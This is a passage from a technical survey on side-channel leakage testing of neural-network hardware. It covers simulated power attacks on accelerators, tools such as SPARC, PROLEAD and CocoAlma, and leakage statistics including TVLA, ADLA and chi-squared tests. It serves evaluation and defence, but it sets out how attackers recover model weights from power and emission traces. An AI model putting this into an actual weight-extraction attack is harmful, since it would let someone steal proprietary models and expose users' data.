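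The simulated attacker knows the structure of the array, chooses the inputs and runs CPA with the Hamming distance of the element's register as the leakage model. The correlation was high for the first weight's true value, 23, but nearly as high for 46, 92 and 184.

Each of these numbers is twice the one before, and doubling only shifts the bits, as in the earlier CPA example. The Hamming distance produces the same tie. Suppose the input changes from 1 to 2. With a weight of 23, the register goes from 23 (010111) to 46 (101110), which changes four bits. With a weight of 46, it goes from 46 (0101110) to 92 (1011100), which also changes four bits. The same holds for any pair of inputs, so more traces cannot break the tie. The list ends at 184 because the next value, 368, does not fit in 8 bits.

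The size of the tie depends on the weight. The eight powers of two from 1 to 128 all tie with one another, while an odd weight above 127 ties with no other value. CPA on the first element therefore narrows the 255 non-zero values to at most eight candidates.

As before, adding a second product helps separate them, but an attacker who knows neither weight can still confuse a column with one in which every weight is doubled. For example, with weights of 23 and 5 and inputs of 1, the sum is 28, which has three 1 bits. Doubling both weights gives 56, which also has three. The attacker can rule out the halved column if any weight is odd, and the doubled column if any weight is above 127. Long columns will therefore rarely have this problem.

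Nešković and colleagues also simulated a template attack. The attacker can set some inputs to zero to keep most of the elements inactive and study a few at a time. Fifteen traces per weight were enough to recover all nine weights. They then added random noise to the traces and repeated both attacks. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variation that comes from the data divided by the variation that comes from noise.

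| Signal-to-noise ratio | Weights recovered by CPA | Weights recovered by template attack |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.0 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 3.5 to 4.0 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2.0 to 3.5 | None | 9 of 9 |
| Below 2.0 | None | None |

An attacker can make up for noise by recording more traces, as Nešković and colleagues acknowledge, so a designer should not treat a noise level of 2.0 or 3.5 as safe. The template attack tolerated more noise than CPA. This result is more useful, because it means a team that simulates only CPA will overestimate the security of its design.

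To check the power model, they wrote the same array as a real circuit, synthesised it and calculated its power use with a commercial netlist tool. They compared 20,000 traces from each source. For a single processing element the correlation was at most 0.65, so the system model explained at most about 42% of the variation in netlist power. For the whole array they report a rank correlation of 0.27, which measures only whether the two tend to rise and fall together. They conclude that the model follows the same trends, which is fair for one element, but 0.27 is low for an array of nine, and commercial arrays are far larger. A model like this can expose a structural weakness, such as inputs that let an attacker isolate one weight, but it is too rough to predict how many traces an attack on the chip would need.

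### Compute-in-memory

Some newer accelerators do part of the arithmetic inside the memory that stores the weights, which saves the energy of moving them. Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, tested a small design of this kind before manufacture. It stores 4-bit weights in ordinary memory cells, multiplies them by one input bit at a time and adds the results in a tree of adders. They synthesised the adder tree for a 40-nanometre process and simulated its power use at the netlist level.

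The attacker first chooses inputs that let only one 4-bit weight reach the adder tree. The power use then depends on the number of 1 bits in that weight, and a clustering algorithm sorts the traces into five groups, for zero to four 1 bits. This immediately identifies weights of 0 and 15, because only 0 has no 1 bits and only 15 has four.

The attacker separates the other values by adding a known weight to each. The weights 7, 11, 13 and 14 all have three 1 bits. Adding 1 gives 8, 12, 14 and 15, which have one, two, three and four 1 bits, so each sum has its own power level. Mir and colleagues recovered every weight this way, without profiling a second device.

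The researchers simulated traces without noise. They expect the attack to survive noise because the power levels are far apart, but they did not test this. The published chip on which they based their design has 64 units, each with its own adder tree, and a probe on the supply line would measure their combined power. The simulation therefore supports only the narrower finding that the design lets an attacker switch weights on one at a time. A designer can act on this finding before knowing how noisy the chip will be.

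### Tracing a leak to its source with SPARC

A system model is too coarse to show which part of a finished circuit leaks, and a netlist simulation is often too slow to repeat after each change. SPARC works at the macro-cell level, between the two. It ranks the signals that leak a cryptographic key and identifies the software instructions responsible.

The first step is to mark the secret. SPARC pairs every signal in the design with a second signal, called a taint, that is 1 when the first signal's value depends on the secret. At the start, only the key's taint is 1. When an adder combines a tainted value with an untainted one, the result becomes tainted, so the simulation tracks the key through the circuit.

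SPARC then adds a third signal, the leakage shadow, which shows where power use can depend on the secret. For bit $i$ of a signal $s$ in clock cycle $t$, it is

$s_{\text{leak}}[i][t] = (s[i][t] \oplus s[i][t-1]) \wedge s_{\text{taint}}[i][t]$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if the bit differs from its value in the previous cycle, and $\wedge$ gives 1 only if both sides are 1. The leakage shadow is 1 when a bit has changed and depends on the secret. Suppose a 4-bit register goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) and only its two lowest bits are tainted. All four bits change, but the leakage shadow is 0011. For logic between registers, where several changes can happen within one cycle, SPARC makes the more conservative assumption that every tainted bit may leak.

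In each cycle, one counter counts the tainted bits that changed, which corresponds to the Hamming distance, and another counts the tainted bits that are 1, which corresponds to the Hamming weight. In the example, the first counter rises by 2 and the second by 0. These counts form the simulated trace, which excludes changes unrelated to the secret.

Next, SPARC runs the program many times with each of two keys, pairing runs that have the same input so that only the key differs within a pair. It applies the TVLA t-test to each clock cycle and groups neighbouring cycles that fail into intervals. Because the traces are noise-free, 20 runs per key were enough for unmasked programs. The developers used 100 for masked AES.

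To find the signal responsible, SPARC compares two detailed simulations, one for each key. For every tainted signal it counts the bits that differ between them over the failing interval $W$:

$\Delta_s = \sum_{t \in W} \mathrm{HW}(s_{K_0}[t] \oplus s_{K_1}[t])$

HW is the Hamming weight, and $K_0$ and $K_1$ are the two keys. The signal with the largest total ranks first. SPARC also logs the program counter, the register that holds the address of the current instruction, and uses it to look up the function and line of source code.

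The developers tested three programs on three open-source processors, and all nine combinations leaked. On Proteus, a processor that can execute instructions out of order, masked AES exposed the key on the memory bus, in the buffer that puts results back in order and in the branch predictor. SPARC traced the leaks to functions including the one that adds the key and one that copies memory. The masking was sound in theory, but the processor handled the key in ways the scheme did not account for.

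| Processor | AES, unmasked and masked | Kyber-512 |
|---|---|---|
| Ibex (small 32-bit) | 1 min 25 s | 13 min 34 s |
| Rocket (64-bit) | 13 min 45 s | 4 h 14 min |
| Proteus (32-bit, out-of-order) | 24 min 34 s | 10 h 4 min |

These times are for a desktop computer and include building the simulation and finding the causes. The developers compare them with the 60 hours an earlier method took to rank the gates of a netlist with roughly 100,000 cells. Another method, which tracked secrets at RTL, took 27 hours for one small cipher circuit. A third takes up to 35 hours to derive a leakage model for Ibex and has to start again after every hardware change, but unlike SPARC, it gives a proof. These methods ran on different designs, so the times show only the rough scale of the difference. SPARC gains much of its speed by ignoring irrelevant activity. On Ibex, only about 16% of signals both lay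 on a leaky path and switched.

SPARC leaves out glitches and covers only the parts of the circuit that the chosen inputs exercise. A correctly masked value can also rank high without leaking, because it still differs between two runs with different keys even though its average power use is the same. The developers list a check of the ranking against netlist simulations as future work.

### Treating the weights as the secret

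To test a neural network instead of a cipher, a team would mark the memory that holds the weights as secret and compare two sets of weights on the same inputs. It would have to choose the sets carefully, because if one has the weight 23 where the other has 46, their products with any given input contain the same number of 1 bits, and the test can miss a leak that reveals other weights. Testing several random pairs of sets would avoid this.

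An unprotected network would almost certainly fail, as with TVLA on measured traces, because the taint spreads through nearly all the arithmetic. The team would learn more from the ranking, especially if it changed only one weight between the two sets and stopped the simulation at the end of that layer. It could then see whether the weight leaks mainly from the multiplier, the register for the running sum or the bus that brings the weight from memory.

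The run time looks manageable for small networks. The Kyber simulations covered 2 million clock cycles. If run time grows in proportion to the number of cycles, a network that takes 10 million cycles would need a little over an hour on Ibex and about two days on Proteus.

An accelerator without instructions has no program counter, so the team would need to log which layer and weight the hardware is processing in each cycle. To protect a user's data rather than the weights, the team would mark the input buffer as secret, keep the weights fixed and compare the estimated leakage for inputs from two classes.

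### Tools for masked circuits and for quick screening

Masking allows a stricter test, because a tool can check that no part of the circuit depends on the secret itself. CocoAlma and PROLEAD, the two masking tools in OpenTitan's development cycle, check this without a power model. They don't apply to an unprotected network, which has no masking to check.

CocoAlma uses formal verification, a mathematical proof covering all possible inputs, to determine whether the shares of a secret can combine anywhere in the circuit, including through glitches. It reports where and when they do. Gigerl, Hadzic and colleagues (2020) used its predecessor, Coco, to verify one masked component of a cipher on a modified Ibex processor in about 156 seconds. The proof assumes that the random numbers used for masking are good. lowRISC calls this the tool's main limitation, because real chips produce these numbers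 with a generator that CocoAlma cannot assess together with the masking.

PROLEAD simulates the netlist with a fixed input and with random inputs, and tests statistically whether the values inside the circuit differ between the two groups. *PROLEAD* (Müller and Moradi, 2022) reports that the tool examines a complete masked AES circuit in about an hour, while formal tools can handle only small parts of one. The tool can miss a leak that its simulated inputs rarely trigger. It calculates how many simulations are needed to keep that risk small, but a pass is still not a proof. For instance, OpenTitan's AES circuit passed, but the researchers who helped run the test pointed out a possible weakness in its random number generator, which lowRISC replaced before tape-out. *PROLEAD_SW* (Zeitschner, Müller and Moradi, 2023) extended the method to masked software compiled for ARM processors and found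 weaknesses in several public implementations.

Because synthesis can undo masking, a team has to repeat an RTL test on the netlist. Keysight's webinar *Reducing Cost & Risk with Inspector Pre-Silicon Side Channel Analysis* demonstrates a commercial tool on 1,000 simulated runs of masked AES. The RTL passed TVLA, but the same design leaked after synthesis, and the tool located the leak in the cipher's substitution step. The leakage fell considerably when the engineers told the synthesis software to preserve the masking signals. This is a vendor's demonstration, and it covers only a cipher.

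Teams that build neural networks for FPGAs face an additional risk if they let a compiler generate the RTL. Sarma, Chaudhuri and Karfa (2026) warn in *Controller–Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High-Level Synthesis* that such compilers were never designed for security and that their optimisations may weaken masking. A team that masks its weights in the source code should therefore also check the generated circuit.

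SCAR is a much looser test, meant for finding likely trouble spots in RTL. In *SCAR*, Srivastava, Das and colleagues (2023) turn the design into a graph and train a neural network to label its parts as leaky or not, using features such as the number of bit changes and the number of paths to the key. They trained it on a single AES circuit, labelling two modules as leaky because earlier research had attacked them. On other ciphers they report up to 100% precision, meaning that in the best case everything SCAR flagged was leaky. They give the best recall, the share of leaky parts found, as 90.48% in one part of the paper and 97.88% in another.

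SCAR can therefore point to modules that resemble known weak spots in ciphers, but it cannot show that the remaining modules are safe. Its training did not cover multiply-and-accumulate units. Its automatic repairs also need checking. In Srivastava and colleagues' example, the repaired code adds the same random mask to both inputs of an exclusive-or, so the masks cancel and the output is as exposed as before.

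### Simulated and measured traces from the same chip

The methods described so far all predict leakage from a design. To test how accurate these predictions are, researchers need a chip whose complete design they have. *Saidoyoki*, a test board from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, carries two such chips. Its developers want to understand two kinds of error: simulated leakage that measurements do not confirm, and measured leakage that the simulation missed. They describe both problems as hard and, to their knowledge, unsolved.

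Shanmugam and Schaumont measured the gap in *Improving Side-channel Leakage Assessment Using Pre-silicon Leakage Models*. They ran the same cipher software on a RISC-V chip of their own design and on a simulation of its netlist. The table gives the average number of traces they needed to recover one byte of the key.

| Cipher and attack | Simulated traces | Measured traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ascon, CPA | 8 | 2,000 |
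| Ascon, template attack | 2 | 573 |
| Xoodyak, CPA | 91 | 700,000 |
| Xoodyak, template attack | 84 | 520 |

The simulation led to the same key as the measurements and correctly identified the instruction that stores the result in memory as the main source of leakage. In the measured Ascon traces, however, the leakage was spread over a longer time. Shanmugam and Schaumont attribute this to noise, an unsteady trigger signal and possibly an unexplained effect of the external memory chip. They also calculated the power use with data for a 130-nanometre process, although the chip uses a 180-nanometre one, which may explain part of the difference.

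No fixed factor converts the number of traces a simulated attack needs into the number a measured attack needs. Compared with simulation, the measured attack needed 250 times as many traces for CPA on Ascon, about 7,700 times as many for CPA on Xoodyak and only about 6 times as many for the template attack on Xoodyak. Suppose a device must resist attacks that use up to 100,000 traces, and a simulated attack succeeds with about 90. Going by the two Xoodyak ratios, an attack on the real device could need about 540 traces, which fails the requirement, or about 690,000, which meets it, so the team would have to measure the device to find out.

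It is also hard to judge how realistic simulated traces are in general. Buhan and colleagues found no agreed procedure for comparing simulated with measured traces, and many developers just put two plots side by side. The comparisons on the Worcester chip used ciphers, and Nešković and colleagues checked their accelerator model only against another simulation. A team working on a neural-network accelerator therefore has even less basis for converting its simulated results into a number of real traces.

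Once a chip exists, measuring traces is also faster than simulating them. Simulating one Ascon trace took about 5 minutes, or 30 seconds per trace with ten simulations in parallel, while measuring one took 0.15 seconds. CPA needed so few simulated traces that simulation and measurement each took about 5 minutes in total. But simulating the 9,000 traces for the template attack would take about three days even in parallel, while measuring as many on the chip would take under 25 minutes.

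Simulated traces can still reduce the number of measurements needed once the chip exists. Shanmugam and Schaumont trained a neural network to recover key bytes from simulated traces, then continued its training on measured ones. This network needed fewer than 200 measured traces to recover a key byte, compared with about 500 for a network trained only on measurements.

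## Measuring leakage on a prototype or finished device

A leakage test on real hardware compares two groups of runs that differ in one chosen respect, such as the input image. The tester sets a trigger, finds a good place for the probe, records both groups in mixed order and aligns the traces. The tester then calculates a statistic for the difference between the groups at each point in time and flags the points where it exceeds a threshold. Finally, the tester tries an attack at those points to see whether anyone could use the difference.

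### Recording the traces

The oscilloscope has to start recording at the same moment in every run. The simplest trigger is a pin that the firmware switches on at the start of a layer, as in OpenTitan's tests. *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2015), which sets out the procedure behind TVLA, asks vendors to provide such a signal on a device that otherwise matches the final product. An attacker has no such pin. *BarraCUDA* (2023), an attack on neural networks on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, instead started each recording at the rise in emission when the first layer began.

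To measure power, Goodwill and colleagues put a resistor of up to 20 ohms in the supply line and record the voltage across it. The oscilloscope needs a bandwidth of at least half the clock rate for software, or 80% of it for a hardware circuit, and a sampling rate of five times the bandwidth. For software on a 120 MHz microcontroller, that means a bandwidth of 60 MHz and 300 million samples per second. Faster chips can need far higher sampling rates, and the researchers who tested the Jetson boards saw no leakage below 5 billion samples per second.

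The result can depend on where the tester places the probe. *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks* (Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the peak emission at 36 points behind the chip and chose places with a strong, clean signal. But a strong signal doesn't necessarily depend on secret data. BarraCUDA instead ran a leakage test at each candidate position, which takes longer but checks for that dependence. On the newer of its two boards, the usual probe detected no signal from the graphics processor when held over the chip, but it did detect one at some nearby capacitors. A tester who had tried only the chip's surface with that probe would have passed a board that leaks. The best position can also move when the circuit layout changes, so the tester has to search again for each new FPGA build.

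The traces of the two groups should come in random order. Chips and measuring equipment change temperature during a session, and if all the traces of one group come first, this drift can look like leakage. Goodwill and colleagues recommend interleaving the groups for this reason. Strict alternation would deal with the drift, but each run of one group would always follow a run of the other, so the data left in the registers from the previous run would differ between the groups.

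Neural networks produce very long traces. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes tests on an FPGA of a masked network that needed about 3 million clock cycles per image. At 24 MHz, one run took 122 milliseconds and one trace had 15 million points. Recording 2 million traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and a high-end PC needed three days to compute one plot of the results. For later versions of the design, the researchers recorded only two short windows, one covering the transition from the input layer to the first hidden layer and the other covering the output layer. This is reasonable when the same circuit computes every layer, but a pass applies only to the parts of the run that were recorded.

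Even with a good trigger, the same operation can occur at slightly different points in different traces. Static alignment corrects this by picking a distinctive stretch of one trace and shifting every other trace to best match it. If the clock is unsteady, this works less well farther from the chosen stretch. Elastic alignment stretches and compresses the traces to match them along their whole length, but on the Jetson boards it also weakened the leakage. BarraCUDA therefore used elastic alignment to find where the leakage occurred and static alignment at those points for the attack.

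Aligning traces can also hide differences in running time between inputs. Those differences alone may be enough for an attacker, so it makes sense to test running time before alignment. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) compared the times of 5,000 runs with a fixed input and 5,000 with random inputs, and found significant differences for all three activation functions tested, including ReLU.

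### Comparing the groups with TVLA

TVLA applies Welch's t-test to each point of the traces separately. For groups A and B, the statistic is

$t = \dfrac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the measurements at that point, $s^2$ their variance and $n$ the number of traces. The numerator is the difference between the means, and the denominator is the size of difference to expect from noise. The usual limits of 4.5 and −4.5 apply to $t$.

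Suppose the means differ by 0.1 millivolts and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 millivolt in both groups. With 1,000 traces per group, $t$ is about 2.2 and the point passes, but with 5,000 traces per group from the same device, $t$ is 5.0 and it fails. Because $t$ grows with the square root of the number of traces, a difference half as large needs four times as many traces to reach the same $t$.

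Goodwill and colleagues tried the procedure on three AES devices. A smart card without countermeasures failed after four minutes of recording, with a $t$ of up to 74.9. For a masked FPGA design, $t$ stayed below 4 in every test over three hours and 216,000 traces. They limit the test to a few hours so that a laboratory can run it without a specialist in attacks.

### Choosing what differs between the groups

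For a neural network, the tester has to decide which data to vary and which to hold fixed, and the meaning of a failure depends on that choice.

| What differs between the groups | What stays the same | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed input against random inputs | All weights | Some computation depends on the input |
| Two values of a single input number | All weights and all other inputs | Some step that uses this number is visible |
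| One fixed value of a weight against random values | All inputs and all other weights | The traces depend on this weight |
| Inputs of one class against inputs of the others | All weights | The traces depend on the class |

The most common choice is to vary the whole input. *No TPU Left Behind*, for instance, keeps the unprotected model's weights the same in both groups and varies only the inputs. An unprotected network is almost certain to fail this test, because different images change the numbers in every layer. A network with published weights would fail in the same way, so the failure is weak evidence about how well the device protects its weights.

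For AES, Goodwill and colleagues count only leakage from the middle third of the encryption in this test, which leaves out the handling of the known input and output. A tester cannot simply leave out the first and last layers of a neural network, because attacks on the weights usually begin at the first layer and the last layer computes the class.

Whether a device passes a leakage test depends on which asset the team wants to protect. For example, the masked FPGA network leaked throughout the run with its random number generators switched off. With them on, $t$ stayed within the limits except briefly at the start, while the hardware loaded the image's pixels. The researchers consider this leakage harmless because only the weights are secret. That is a fair conclusion if the team wants to protect only its model, but the same result would be a failure if the team had also promised to protect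 users' images.

Varying a weight while the inputs stay fixed is a more direct test of whether the weights leak. BarraCUDA used the same input throughout and set every weight but one to zero. That weight had a fixed non-zero value in the first group of traces and a new random value for each run in the second. With 30,000 traces, $t$ crossed 4.5 near the start of the layer's arithmetic. Repeating the test for every weight showed when each one leaks. The zeros probably make the leak easier to find than in a trained network, where the other weights add activity, so 30,000 is not an estimate for a real product.

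Both groups also need the same preparation. NVIDIA's software for running networks needs a fresh session each time a weight changes, but not when the weights stay the same. If only one group goes through this extra step, it can produce a difference between the groups. A careful tester reloads the model before every run in both groups, even when the weight hasn't changed, and starts recording only after loading finishes.

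To assess the risk to a user's privacy, evaluators can group traces by input class. Liu and colleagues compared traces from one class of pictures with traces from the other nine, for two versions of a network with different number formats, and found similar leakage in both. They also describe earlier work that used t-tests to compare running times on an ordinary processor for every pair of classes. Most pairs differed, mainly because the running time of max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, depended on the data.

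### False alarms in long traces

Each point has about a 6.8 in a million chance of crossing the 4.5 threshold by luck. This hardly matters for a short recording of an encryption, but a network's trace has so many points that a device without leakage can easily fail. *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure* (Ding, Zhang et al.) calculates the chance of at least one false alarm and the threshold that would limit this chance to 1%.

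| Points per trace | Chance of a false alarm at 4.5 | Threshold for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.42 |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 4.89 |
| 100,000 | 49.6% | 5.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 5.73 |

The corrected thresholds limit the overall chance of a false alarm to $\alpha$ over $N$ independent points by allowing each point a chance of $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}$, which is close to $\alpha/N$. Neighbouring points of a real trace are not independent, since the same switching activity affects several of them. The true chance of a false alarm is therefore lower than the table gives, which makes the corrected thresholds somewhat cautious.

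The rule that a crossing must recur in a second set of traces comes from Goodwill and colleagues, who also require it to be in the same direction. With 500,000 independent points, a device without leakage would fail this test about once in 90,000 attempts. However, the rule makes the test less sensitive, because each set contains only half the traces. A leak with a $t$ of 6 over all the traces averages about 4.2 in each half, so this test would usually miss it, whereas a single test on all the traces with a threshold of 5.33 would usually catch it. Repetition is still the better protection against a disturbance that affected only one session. If time allows, a team can apply the corrected threshold to the full set and then repeat the measurement for the points that failed.

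Another approach is to use the results at all the points together. Without leakage, about 100 of 100,000 points should have a result so large that it occurs by luck only once in a thousand times. If a tester finds 250 such points, something is probably leaking, even if no single point crosses the threshold. Ding and colleagues recommend a statistic called Higher Criticism for this. It sorts the points by their p-values, where a p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme without leakage, and calculates for the $i$-th smallest value $p_{(i)}$

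$HC_i = \dfrac{\sqrt{N}\,(i/N - p_{(i)})}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}$

In the example, with $i = 250$ and $p_{(i)} = 0.001$, this gives about 15. Ding and colleagues set the limit at 10.1 for a 1% chance of a false alarm. The method suits a network in principle, because thousands of multiplications may each leak a little. But correlation between neighbouring points is a bigger problem than with a simple threshold, since one chance disturbance can produce a cluster of small p-values. A tester should check the limit on traces from two groups that don't differ.

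### Anderson–Darling leakage assessment

TVLA compares only means. Suppose the measurements at one point are 4.8, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.2 in one group and 3.0, 3.1, 6.9 and 7.0 in the other. Both means are 5.0, so $t$ is zero, even though the second group is much more spread out. Countermeasures can produce such differences because they often reduce the shift in the mean without making the two distributions identical.

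Mikulec and colleagues therefore propose Anderson–Darling leakage assessment (ADLA), which compares the complete distributions. The tester takes $n$ measurements from each group and sorts all $2n$ of them by size. $M_i$ is the number of measurements from the first group among the $i$ smallest. If the groups don't differ, $M_i$ should be close to half of $i$. The statistic adds up the squared deviations from this expectation:

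$A^2 = \dfrac{1}{n^2}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{2n-1}\dfrac{(2nM_i - ni)^2}{i(2n-i)}$

The denominator is smallest at the two ends of the sorted list, so $A^2$ gives more weight to differences among unusually low or high measurements. For the eight measurements above, $A^2$ is about 1.1. It averages 1 for two large groups drawn from the same distribution, so the result from four traces per group is not evidence of leakage. If the same pattern continued, $A^2$ would pass the threshold at roughly 45 traces per group, while $t$ would stay at zero however many traces the tester recorded.

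Mikulec and colleagues set the threshold for $A^2$ at 11.18 so that a point without leakage exceeds it by chance with a probability of $6.8 \times 10^{-6}$, the same as the probability that $|t|$ exceeds 4.5. No simple formula gives this threshold, so they approximated the distribution of $A^2$ by a curve with the same first four moments. An earlier version of their study used a threshold of 11.99 because it allowed half the false-positive probability.

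The method was tested on a network that recognises handwritten digits on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The network has 784 inputs and uses 32-bit floating-point weights. Shuffling protected the multiplications. Each neuron computes 784 products, so a given product falls at a given moment in only one run out of 784 on average. A difference in the mean shrinks by the same factor, so TVLA would need about 615,000 (784²) times as many traces to reach the same $t$.

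Mikulec and colleagues tried two settings that compared a fixed input value with random ones and two that compared two fixed values, using between 250 and 25,000 traces per group. In their detailed example, with 25,000 traces per group, $A^2$ was above 11.18 at three points of the trace, while no point was above 4.5 with TVLA.

This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each trace had 108,300 points, and at $6.8 \times 10^{-6}$ per point, luck alone would produce

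$108{,}300 \times 6.8 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.74$

crossings on average if the points were independent. The chance of at least one would be about 52%, and the chance of three or more about 4%. Since neighbouring points are correlated, a single lucky event could also push several of them over the threshold together, so three crossings close to each other should count as little more than one. The calculation behind the threshold also assumes continuous data. Measuring equipment rounds every measurement to one of a limited number of levels, so many measurements are exactly equal, and the true false-alarm rate may differ somewhat from the nominal one.

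Much of the evidence therefore comes from the follow-up attack. Mikulec and colleagues ran CPA with up to 50,000 traces to try to recover a weight's exponent, the 8 bits that set the rough size of a floating-point number. They ran it once at the point ADLA had selected and once at the point TVLA had selected. They scored each possible exponent by the highest correlation among the candidate weights with that exponent. At the ADLA point, the correct exponent rose in the ranking as the number of traces grew and finally came first. At the TVLA point, its rank stayed worse over the same range.

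At a point without leakage, the correct exponent would rank first by chance about once in 256 attempts, and the steady improvement in its rank makes chance even less likely. Mikulec and colleagues averaged the ranks over ten random orders of the traces, which helps for smaller numbers of traces. With all 50,000, however, the ten orders contain the same data, so the final result comes from a single experiment on a single weight. The exponent was 123, which places the weight between 1/16 and 1/8 in size but leaves its sign and exact value unknown. The attack is good evidence that the shuffled network leaked where TVLA had found nothing, but it does not show that an attacker could copy the model.

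In the earlier version of the study, the device combined shuffling with random delays. ADLA found two points above its threshold with 850 traces per group, and TVLA again found none. During these measurements, the chip had too little memory for the full network, so it computed only the first hidden neuron. Computing more layers would have made the traces longer and the false-alarm problem worse.

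### Chi-squared tests and trained classifiers

The chi-squared test also compares whole distributions. The tester sorts the measurements at one point into bins and counts how many from each group fall into each bin. The tester then uses the totals to calculate the expected count $E$ for each group in each bin, assuming the groups do not differ. If $F$ is the actual count, the statistic is the sum of $(F-E)^2/E$ over all bins and both groups.

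Moradi, Richter and colleagues give an example in *Leakage Detection with the χ2-Test* with 120 measurements in one group, 100 in the other and four bins. The χ2 total is 8.64, of which 7.5 comes from one bin that holds nine measurements from the larger group and none from the smaller. Without leakage, a total at least this high occurs about 3.5% of the time. They require a probability below 1 in 100,000, so this result does not count as a detection.

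The chi-squared test is most useful on masked hardware. Moradi and colleagues measured a cipher circuit that splits each value into three shares. With 5 million traces, a t-test on the means detected nothing, while the chi-squared test detected clear leakage. A higher-order t-test, in which the tester subtracts the mean from the measurements and then squares or cubes them, can also detect such leaks. In simulations with moderate noise, the t-test needed fewer measurements for an unprotected value or one split into two shares, and the chi-squared test needed fewer for four shares. There is therefore little reason to replace TVLA when testing an unprotected network.

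The main difficulty with the chi-squared test is choosing the bins. Moradi and colleagues use one bin for each level the oscilloscope can record, such as 256 for an 8-bit instrument. On the shuffled network, Mikulec and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of measurements. No single number of bins was best throughout. In one setting, the best number was usually 30 for bins of equal width and 10 for bins with equal numbers of measurements. A tester who tries several choices and reports the strongest result will raise more false alarms, so the tester has to choose the bins before measuring. ADLA avoids this choice, which is its clearest practical advantage over the chi-squared test.

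Deep-learning leakage assessment replaces the statistic with a classifier. The tester trains a neural network on traces labelled by group and measures how often it classifies new traces correctly. Without leakage, it should be right half the time. With 2,000 new traces, an accuracy above 55% would be about as unlikely by chance as a $t$ above 4.5. The classifier uses the whole trace, so it can combine many weak leaks, and the tester makes one comparison instead of one per point.

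A classifier may also cope better with poor alignment. *Still Making Noise* (Kim, Picek and colleagues, 2025) describes a deep-learning attack on AES software protected by random delays that needed only about three traces. But it also notes that such networks require a lot of tuning and that an evaluator often can't tell why one has failed. A failed attack doesn't show whether the device leaks nothing or the classifier has learned nothing. Even a successful classifier gives the designer little guidance on what to fix, whereas TVLA and ADLA at least show when the leak occurs.

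### Why a leaky device can pass

A device can pass a leakage test because of a mistake in the measurement. Goodwill (2017), in *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing*, lists disconnected wires, amplifiers left off, a probe that has moved and a sampling rate that is too low. Mistakes after the recording can also hide leakage. If the list of groups is off by one, each trace carries the label of the next run, so the labels have almost nothing to do with the traces and any leakage disappears from the plot.

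Goodwill's remedy is to show that the same set-up detects leakage known to be present. Without this check, a pass is weak evidence that the device does not leak. For ciphers, testers usually use the unprotected output. For a neural network, they could use the loading of the input image or the output class. With a masked design, the tester can also switch off the random numbers and confirm that the test then fails. Rambus' *Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA) Derived Test Requirements (DTR) with AES* (2015) calls for a similar demonstration on unmasked cryptography.

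The masked FPGA network's developers, for example, ran a second-order test on one masked logic gate, expecting to find leakage because theory predicts it for two shares. They found none with 10 million traces because the signal from a single gate was too weak. When they built 32 copies of the gate with the same inputs, the leakage was obvious with 500,000 traces. Without this second experiment, the first result would have looked like strong evidence of security.

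The t-test can also miss a leak if the fixed input happens to produce about the same average power as the random ones. Moradi and colleagues recorded traces of a cipher with eight fixed inputs and compared them in pairs. Different pairs revealed leakage in different parts of the trace. A team should therefore repeat the test with several fixed images or weights.

TVLA also examines one point at a time, which Samwel lists as a limitation. It can therefore miss leakage from a masked network that handles the two shares of a weight one after the other, even though an attacker can combine the two points. Examples in Standaert (2018) of what a leakage test can miss include attacks that combine a great many points and static leakage, the small current that flows while the chip is not switching. An attacker can measure this current if they can slow the clock.

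A pass applies only to the traces, set-up and test that produced it. A useful report would state, for instance, that no point exceeded 5.73 in a first-order test with 500,000 traces per group, taken from one probe position on one build. It would also state that the same set-up detected the loading of the image. Readers can then see that the test didn't cover second-order attacks or an attacker with 10 million traces.

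### From detection to attack

A failed test doesn't show how much effort an attack would take. The size of the $t$ statistic depends on how different the tester made the two groups and how many traces they recorded, so the same device can reach a $t$ of 50 in a thorough test and 5 in a short one. Some points that fail are also useless to an attacker. They may come from public data, or from a deep layer whose inputs the attacker can't predict without first recovering the weights of every earlier layer.

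Leakage detection still reduces the work of trying an attack. In the ADLA experiment, it narrowed 108,300 points to a handful worth attacking. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) also recommend these tests to product designers because a failure gives them feedback about the remaining leaks. BarraCUDA used a quick check that many teams could copy. For a few of the weights that TVLA had flagged, it calculated the number of bits that change in the running sum and confirmed that this number correlated with the traces at the same moment. This check takes much less work than a complete attack and rules out most false alarms.

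To estimate how much effort an attack takes, the tester has to carry it out. Profiled attacks are appropriate where possible, since Kim and colleagues regard them as the worst case for the device. For attacks on weights, the usual measures are the success rate and guessing entropy, which is the average rank of the correct candidate.

The two measures can give different impressions. Suppose five attacks place the correct weight at ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 40. The success rate of 60% is alarming, while the guessing entropy of 9 sounds safer, even though four of the five attacks ranked the correct weight first or second. It is best to report both measures, at several numbers of traces. For a neural network, neither measure accounts for how far a wrong guess is from the true weight. An attacker who guesses 24 when the weight is 23 has failed by both measures, but would probably end up with a model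 that works almost as well as the original. A team that wants to protect its model from copying should also rebuild the network from the recovered weights and measure its accuracy.

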